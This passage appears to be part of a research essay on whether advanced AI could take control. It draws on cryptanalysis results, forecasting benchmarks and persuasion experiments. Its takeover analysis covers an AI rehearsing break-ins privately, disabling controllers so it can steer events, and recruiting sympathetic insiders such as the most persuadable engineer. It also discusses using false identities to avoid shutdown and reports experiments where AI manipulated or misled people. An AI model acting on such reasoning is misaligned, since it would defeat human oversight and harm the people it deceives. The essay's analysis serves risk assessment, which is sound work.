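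HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Two copies of the model investigated the idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to exploit it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of

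2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

This is a large improvement on the best human effort, but the limits from complexity theory still hold. The computation needed for the new attack also grows exponentially with the size of the key, so users could restore the original security by doubling the key size, although HAWK would then lose much of its appeal. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Human experts have also broken candidate standards late in the process. An attack on one of them, SIKE, took an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result therefore stands out for its speed, its cost, and how little expertise the human partner needed.

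Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to attack AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The full version scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer. The model found an attack on the seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The attack is still far from practical, because the attacker would first have to obtain encryptions of about 2^105 chosen messages. For three other well-known cryptographic methods, the model's improvements were less than tenfold. The full AES cipher is intact, and none of the findings affects a system in use. After decades of scrutiny, the best cryptographic methods seem to leave little room for better attacks, at least by the models of mid-2026.

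Experts may not be reliable judges of where there is no room left for improvement, however. In its first runs, Mythos Preview stopped working on AES, and its messages described the cipher as the most studied in existence, with nothing easy left to find. It made progress after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. Human cryptographers who believe the same thing about AES may also stop looking too soon.

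### Work that waits for experiments

In mathematics and cryptography, thinking is nearly the whole job. Most science also needs laboratories, and there a faster mind helps less. If a share f of a project's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a drug needs three years of thought and seven years of experiments and trials, with no overlap. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the three years to less than three hours, but the experiments and trials would still take seven years. The whole project would be only about 1.4 times faster.

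Scientists are starting to notice this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made ideas easier to produce, and testing them had become the bottleneck. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) draws the same contrast from the study, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI "may not yet be very good at" still constrain discovery.

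The figures are scientists' own estimates, and the backlog could be growing partly because AI is producing more ideas that aren't worth testing. Still, a study of how scientists use ChatGPT is consistent with the general picture. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. They warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks, but 98% of their respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

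Grace anticipated something like this in 2022. She described a world with little headroom, where science has a brief golden age before the easy discoveries run out again, and progress is very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, "e.g. not in medicine". One of her readers objected that thinking may be the bottleneck even in medicine, if it includes simulation of the kind made possible by AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The objection has some force, because the seven years in the drug example are not fixed. An AI that designed better experiments might need only half as many, which would cut the total to three and a half years. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's test already chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did, but those experiments ran on a chip. People can build more chips and run more tests at once, but that wouldn't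 shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

How much testing would slow down a hostile AI would depend on the weapon. An attacker can test malicious software in seconds, without a laboratory. A new pathogen or a new kind of robot would need physical tests, which take time and leave traces that people might notice.

### From checkable problems to strategy

The most dramatic results of 2026 come from problems whose answers can be checked. Some researchers choose problems for this reason. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems whose proposed solutions a computer program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid may be extremely hard, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

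A reliable check makes failure cheap. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems it tried in October, and the failures did no harm. Suppose that an AI system has a 9% chance of success at each independent attempt on some task. If it can try 50 times and keep whatever works, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.91^50 ≈ 99%

If people shut the system down after its first failure, its chance of success stays at 9%. A system could therefore seem overwhelmingly superhuman at mathematics but be unlikely to overthrow a government, even if each attempt at either had the same chance of success.

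Checks also help developers train AI, because developers can use them to reward right answers automatically. Long-term strategy provides much less of this feedback, as Barak and Edelman argued about running a company, and a rival will also change its behaviour while the plan is under way. AI may therefore have less of an advantage in strategy than in checkable domains, just as its advantage seemed to shrink when Jaffe and Sherburn hid their scoring method.

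The evidence from mathematics and cryptography still should not be dismissed, because the systems that produced it, unlike a chess engine, are not limited to one kind of task. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could also find and exploit weaknesses in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, and the same model can write a business plan or a threatening letter. Any general reasoning skill that helped it with lattices is available for other work, though nobody can yet say how much it helps there.

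The other reason is that an attacker can check some of its work in a real conflict. It can test a break-in on its own copy of the target's software first, and it can confirm that a forged signature passes or that stolen money has arrived. An AI system with a large lead in such tasks could rehearse them privately until they worked, and so take far fewer risks than the 9% example implies. But it could not rehearse how a general would react to a strange order, or whether a government that discovered the break-in would disconnect its networks. How far it could surpass humans there depends on how well anyone can predict what people will do.

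## Prediction and long-term strategy

A plan to take control of a country would depend on guesses about how generals, voters, investors and rival governments would react over months or years. Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence improves such guesses much, and claim that extra skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans. This is one of their main reasons for rejecting Hypothesis 2, that only AI with long-term goals will be powerful in several key domains.

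### Where skill stops paying

A rule of thumb is often enough for very short-term predictions. For example, a large company that exists today will almost certainly exist tomorrow. Longer-term predictions take more data and skill, and good forecasters start to outperform poor ones. Over still longer periods, the outcome depends on so many small events that nobody can do better than a simple baseline, such as the historical average. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions and hopelessly "cloud-like" ones and concentrate on those in between.

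On this view, the returns to skill rise and then fall as the time horizon lengthens. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful at medium horizons, where they place engineering, and they place leading companies and countries at longer ones. If they are right, an AI chief executive can offer a company little that an AI adviser cannot. But if a ten-year strategy falls within the medium range, the AI chief executive could be far ahead.

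They also consider an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition that it cannot explain but that leads to better results in the long run. They cannot rule this out, though they saw no evidence for it in what AI had achieved by 2022. They add that great executives' intuitions are often about which measure to prioritize, such as market share over short-term profit. An AI adviser could state such a judgment in one sentence, and a human could act on it.

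### The arithmetic of chaos

The best-understood reason for a limit on prediction is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is d, the error after time t is roughly

error = d × e^(kt)

where k is the rate of growth. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest that the forecaster can tolerate, so

horizon = (1/k) × ln(tolerance/d)

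Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement buy little extra time. Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes k about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the starting state 1,000 times more precisely gains

ln(1,000) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 20 days

A forecaster who improves the measurements a millionfold can predict 40 days further ahead, but predicting a full year further ahead would require improving them by a factor of about 10^55.

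Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this to AI in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, written for AI Impacts. Their "superintelligence" has unlimited computing power and memory and is limited only by the laws of physics, so anything it cannot do, no lesser system can do either. They argue that it would still start from imperfect measurements, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos can amplify that uncertainty to a visible scale surprisingly quickly. After that point, even a perfect reasoner cannot make reliable predictions to plan with, and intelligence becomes much less useful. Their standard example is the weather, where simulations more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the historical averages for the same place.

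Chaotic systems can still be predictable in some respects. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but the average rainfall is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to politics. Heninger and Johnson argue that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they consider the question at least partly unsolved for whole brains. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. However, nobody has measured k for a government, and institutions exist partly to make people predictable. Soldiers mostly follow orders, for example, and banks mostly honour valid payments. A plan that relied on those regularities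 could reach much further ahead than one based on a particular minister's mood.

One commenter also objected that the post conflates two claims, that an AI would not be omniscient and that it would not be far above humanity. The commenter argued that an AI equivalent to ten trillion exceptionally able people, each running at a hundred times human speed, would be very far above humanity without being omniscient. The formula supports this objection. If humans could foresee events ten days ahead and an AI thirty days ahead, both would face a hard limit, but the AI would have a 20-day advantage in a war.

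### What better forecasts have added to the weather

Weather forecasting shows how much a better model can help in practice. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, but was only about as good at predicting their strength.

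One extra day is valuable to a city that has to evacuate, even if it may seem a small gain for such an advance. It is also about what the mathematics of chaos would suggest. A lead of up to 30% at five days shows that a better model can have a large advantage several days ahead, while the system is still predictable. Barak and Edelman's claim is about predictions beyond that range.

The center uses the model much as a human chief executive would use an AI adviser. It ranks the model among its best tools, but people remain responsible for the forecast. Politics is likely to suit AI less well than weather forecasting, because weather models learn from decades of measurements, get daily feedback, and forecast storms that do not change course in response to predictions.

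### Steering instead of predicting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent that can steer a system doesn't need to predict it far ahead. People cope with unpredictable weather partly by building houses that stay dry in any weather. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post similarly pointed out that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table.

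Suppose again that errors double every two days. An error left alone for 40 days grows about a millionfold. Now suppose that every two days an agent can observe the system and push it back towards the plan, returning the error to its original size. Then the error never more than doubles, and the agent needs a good forecast for only two days at a time, however long the project lasts.

But this only works while the agent can keep observing and intervening. Another commenter added that controllers who react faster can cancel the agent's pushes even if they are much less intelligent, unless the agent disables them first. They can also make themselves hard to predict by acting at random. A guard who chooses his route by rolling dice is as unpredictable to a superintelligence as to a burglar, provided the superintelligence cannot see or influence the dice.

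Steering therefore depends heavily on access and reaction time. An AI system that already manages a company's accounts has both, but would lose them if its network connection were cut. This partly weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, because an AI could pursue a distant goal without the long-range foresight that they think nobody can have. It also partly supports their argument, because if success comes from frequent correction, a human chief executive with AI advisers can make corrections too. The AI chief executive's advantage is then only the time it saves by not waiting for human approval. Waiting for approval might not matter in a price war but could be decisive in a cyberattack.

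An AI also needs only a better plan than its opponent's, not a perfect one. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI has to find just one long-term strategy with a significant advantage over humans, whereas the essay's title implies that no such strategy exists. The reader is logically right, though the essay claims only that its conclusions are more likely true than false. The AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy before trying it, which again requires prediction.

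The value of a slightly better plan depends on how often the two sides compete. If an AI has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests with equal stakes, it has about an 89% chance of finishing ahead. If a single contest decides everything, its chance is 52%. A small advantage in foresight is therefore valuable in trading or bidding for contracts, where a competitor can survive many losses. It is much less valuable in a coup, because a failed attempt usually prevents a second.

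### Forecasting world events

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think these events have a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance that no forecaster can remove, and that the best humans are already close to that limit. They allow that the prediction is not quite precise, because they have not settled how much slack to give for minor human faults such as poor calibration. (A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance finds that about 70% of them happen.)

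The most direct evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which asks AI "bots" and ten professional forecasters the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season in which the two teams competed.

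| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions and compared the bot team with the professional team on 99 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily have been due to chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The summer result, which Wilson published on 1 December, was closer (p = 0.935). Individual professionals remain hard to beat, though less so than before. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer.

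Adding more bots made the team's forecasts worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots diluted the forecasts of the better ones. A large population of AI systems would not necessarily forecast better than a few good ones.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, points the same way by a less direct route. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from databases, such as whether a share price will rise, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The scoring starts from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

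Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. The published index adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the result to a scale on which 100% is perfect and always answering "50%" earns about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. But the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported as early as July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of whether the best system, from Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters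 gave p = 0.41. By 11 August, Cassi's system was ahead on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6, according to Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026).

The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and Dominus counts 57 market questions and 521 database questions from that round that now have answers. The newer AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and not in teams, although research finds that teamwork brings the largest benefits. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that a 2024 snapshot is a poor comparison for systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection about teams is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about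 teams.

More seriously, ForecastBench gave both the humans and many of the AI systems a market price for each market question, taken from ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who copied that price would score 70.93. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering "50%", and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Much of the apparent skill on market questions may therefore come from the crowd that set the price. An AI system planning a secret attack would have no market price to help it predict whether the attack would succeed.

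Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. No team of bots has significantly outperformed a trained human team on these tests, even though Metaculus also asks about non-geopolitical matters such as Tesla's deliveries. Their explanation, that the best humans are already close to the limit that chance imposes, is more doubtful. If it is right, the bots should stop improving at about a score of zero. The bot team gained almost 20 points in a year, and if it pulls clearly ahead in 2027, the best humans were not close to that limit.

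Some evidence suggests that prediction markets, at least, have not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, with one race still undecided. Sixteen races are too few to rule out luck, and the comparison did not include an AI forecaster.

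The professional forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he has changed his mind. He still thinks AI has worse judgment, but now suspects that people often use judgment as a substitute for research they have no time to do. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a system from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. Some of the error that looks irreducible to a human forecaster may come from not having read the relevant documents.

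### From forecasts to plans

To choose between plans, a government or an AI system has to know what would happen under each one, not only how likely an event is. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes this as the next problem for the field. Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a party will win the next election, but that conditional questions, such as how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash, are different.

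About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Barak and Edelman's AI adviser would have to answer such questions all the time, because "sell at a loss to gain market share" is a claim about what would follow from a decision. If AI systems still do worse on these questions, they are currently weaker at the part of forecasting that matters most for strategy. The experts Alexander consulted expect steady improvement, but think the systems still trail the best superforecasters.

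Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy is more likely after its victory even if the party does no harm. To separate cause from coincidence, a forecaster can hold other factors fixed and compare the cases. With ten yes-or-no factors there are

2^10 = 1,024

combinations, which is an absurd amount of work for a human team but an affordable one for an AI system. Alexander says that at least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can reload a real war.

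Forecasting is also unreliable where the past is a poor guide. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and in November AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single surprise. An AI takeover would be at least as unprecedented, so the attacking AI might misjudge its chances as badly as the defenders do.

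### Training for long tasks

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train AI for long-term strategy. They observed in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings.

That observation is out of date. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The formula for the chance of reaching a distant reward is also less discouraging than it looks, because better training on short tasks can reduce the risk of a dead end at each step. If that risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from about 0.004% to 37%. Each tenfold reduction in that risk makes it possible to train on tasks about ten times as long.

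OpenAI's figures on its coding agents give a rough check. If agents ran into dead ends at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square their chance of success. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they should have completed

0.46² ≈ 21%

of those that would take four to eight. They completed 35%. In March the same calculation predicts 5%, and the real figure was 13%. One possible reason is that an agent can notice a mistake and go back, which a chain of fatal steps does not allow. Another is that researchers may hand over only the long tasks that look manageable.

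These tasks take hours, but a corporate strategy takes years. Barak and Edelman expect an AI to acquire most of its basic abilities in training rather than on the job. They estimate that an average worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, and that a future AI might be trained on a trillion. They equate this to 5 million years of a worker's reading, though their figures give 500,000. Even with that much data, no developer can train a system on thousands of completed ten-year strategies and reward the ones that worked. The system would have to learn from historical records and simulations, or apply skills learned from much shorter tasks.

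That last possibility may be the most important, because a series of short successes can achieve a long-term goal. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting company who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Another founder said his system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both accounts but notes that the second result could be luck. Founders have an incentive to report their best results, and such profits usually shrink as the bets grow. But an AI that could keep even a fraction of these gains would become rich without a ten-year plan.

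Barak and Edelman could accept all of this. One of their examples of a short-term goal is choosing the stocks that will earn the most over the next week, and they would expect humans to own the trading systems and keep the profits, as these founders did. A trading account is also about the simplest kind of business, with one measure of success and rapid feedback. To run an ordinary company, an AI would have to judge how staff, customers and regulators would respond to a strategy that none of them had seen before. Alexander's experts still rate AI below the best humans at conditional forecasts of this kind.

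## Persuading people against their own interests

An AI system with no body and no legal rights could rely on people who have both. An engineer could copy its files to another machine, a company director could open a bank account for it, and a laboratory technician could mix whatever it asked for. Karnofsky's scenario relies on such allies. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own nothing, cannot vote, earn no pay and face general suspicion, but are very persuasive. People might give them power out of sympathy, believing they are an oppressed, suffering minority. The main protection in her scenario is that most people understand what the systems want the power for.

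### Four kinds of persuasion

"Persuasion" can mean at least four different things. Suppose an AI system talks to a security guard at a data centre about whether the site's rules are too strict.

- It changes his stated opinion if he tells a survey straight afterwards that the rules are too strict.
- It changes his opinion durably if he still says so a year later.
- It gets him to act if he signs a petition to relax the rules.
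- It gets him to act at serious cost to himself if he lets a stranger into the building, risking his job and perhaps prison.

An AI's plan determines which of these it needs. The guard has to open the door only once, so his change of opinion may not need to last. A campaign to win legal rights for AI would need lasting changes of opinion among millions of voters, but no great sacrifice from any of them.

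### Why sceptics expect a small advantage

Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among the superpowers that an AI might develop. Barak and Edelman doubt this. They write that anyone who has tried to get a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy knows that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns there. But adults, unlike dogs, can follow arguments and believe promises, and confidence tricksters use both to take people's life savings. So people can be persuaded to act against their own interests, though this doesn't prove that a much cleverer fraudster would do much better.

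Grace describes a world in which people soon develop "much better immune responses" to much better advertisements, and nobody can manipulate people far more effectively than humans already have. This protection takes time to develop, and people have to notice that someone is manipulating them.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. As with forecasting, they think the best humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. They complain that tests of AI persuasion usually leave self-interest out. One well-known evaluation asked some people only whether they believed a claim, and asked others to give up a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity voluntarily. As they do for forecasting,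 Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI may have some advantage, in this case because people have limited patience.

People can act against their interests knowingly or unknowingly. Someone who puts his savings into a fake investment thinks he is serving his own interests. A deceiver only has to misinform the victim, not overcome his self-interest, so experiments on deception are relevant to the prediction even if nobody in them makes a deliberate sacrifice.

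### Changing opinions

Early comparisons of AI and human persuasiveness gave mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues studied 900 people in online debates. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponents, it was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, excluding ties. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and humans across studies. The results depended heavily on the setting, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

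Personal details may also matter less than the debate experiment suggests. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The researchers expect these methods to matter more than personalisation or larger models. Where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

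In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged about 16,000 text conversations with 4,055 people to compare AI with experts. Each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI or human persuader. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included the top tenth of entrants in an earlier persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

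| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

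The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Among both humans and AIs, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of the claims were false.

These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the best humans matched the AI at equal speed. But they had called speed irrelevant in most areas, and here it seems to account for the AI's whole lead. The AI's advantage might disappear on a telephone call, where both sides are limited to the pace of speech, although the experiment did not test this. Even without a lead in any one conversation, AI would have an advantage in numbers because it can be copied, unlike a champion debater.

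Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. One conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect on opinions that lasts for months.

### Getting people to act

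*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI systems tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral AI chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Neither experiment included human persuaders.

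The methods that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support a petition, and got signatures mainly from people who did. An AI's advantage over humans in debate is therefore weak evidence that it would have an advantage in getting people to act. An AI seeking human allies might also do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents, which makes Grace's scenario of people who pity AI systems more plausible.

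AI has beaten professionals at raising very small donations. In another experiment from the debater study, with 2,888 people, an AI and 18 canvassers asked people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when people received another £1, neither effect was detectable. The sums in the experiment were also far smaller than those the canvassers' firm usually collects. The firm once raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

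In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared AI with written material instead of human persuaders. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim, and others read cards that favoured one side. On investments, people who talked to the AI were more likely than those who read the cards to change their minds and to stake a small bonus on their choice. On health supplements, the AI was much less successful, and in one condition it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

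In some conversations, the AI was explicitly instructed to manipulate. In those about public policy, the instructions raised the share of AI replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the AI significantly more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. People may resist such crude tactics, but the AI may also have used them more when a listener was already resisting.

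### Acting at a cost

None of these actions required much sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a test with £20 at stake, so a £1 donation would be unlikely to change their minds.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people against their own interests, because following bad advice cost quiz takers money. In the main experiment, which had 1,242 participants, quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time after talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4% of the time after talking to a human. Some would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice, so the ten-point gap is more informative than either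 figure.

The AI was therefore better than people at misleading others in ways that harmed them. But the victims lost only part of a quiz reward, and they did not know they were losing it. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no special training, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained humans.

Experiments are unlikely to go much further because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm. Outside the laboratory, people have linked chatbots to several suicides, including a 14-year-old's, and to one man's attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. At least one of the deaths followed weeks of conversation, which a 14-minute experiment cannot reproduce. But these cases have no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed or whether a human would have had as much influence.

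The prediction is still unresolved, because nobody has compared AI with trained humans when the listener had a lot to lose. AI has beaten trained humans at changing opinions and raising donations of pennies, and it has beaten untrained humans at deceiving people who had a little to lose.

### Do people become immune?

Something like Grace's immune response did appear in Liu and colleagues' quiz. The AI's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

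Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, investigated when people follow wrong advice from an AI. People answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser before answering again. Some had an AI adviser that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the unreliable AI 48% of the time and the reliable one 38% of the time.

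In this experiment, people became immune only if they found out that the AI had misled them. Someone who buys a bad product because of an advertisement usually finds out soon, but an official who approves a flawed safety report on an AI's advice may not find out until it is too late. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has proposed defensive AI advisers, which might provide an earlier warning.

### Choosing targets and earning trust

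An AI seeking power might need to persuade only one engineer out of thousands, rather than the average person. It could approach many people, or the same person many times, and win trust through years of useful service before asking for anything improper.

Many attempts are an advantage only if refusals do little harm. Suppose that each person the AI approaches has a chance p of agreeing and a chance r of raising an alarm that ends the plan. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody raises the alarm is

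p ÷ (p + r)

If 1% of the people an AI approaches agree and 4% raise the alarm, the AI has a 20% chance of persuading someone before anyone raises the alarm. If only 0.1% raise the alarm, the chance is about 91%. Fraudsters can write to millions of people because a single report rarely stops them. An AI system whose developers would shut it down after one credible report is in a much weaker position, unless it can hide behind false identities.

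None of these experiments tested persuasion of people in sensitive positions. In the debater study, AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Security staff also have rules and colleagues to consult, and an outside AI may not be able to reach them. But if persuading any one engineer would be enough, the AI could pick the most persuadable one, and average effects are a poor guide to how persuadable that engineer is.

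Researchers have tested repeated persuasion only on a small scale. Liu and colleagues' results over ten questions suggest that it becomes less effective, but those conversations took place in a single quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated political conversations would sustain or increase the effects.

Jones and colleagues came closest to testing trust earned through service. In their first experiment, an AI that had given correct advice four times could still persuade people to accept a false answer on the fifth question. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. Trust in the AI tended to start high rather than build up gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. An AI may therefore need less of a record than this argument supposes,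 at least for puzzles.

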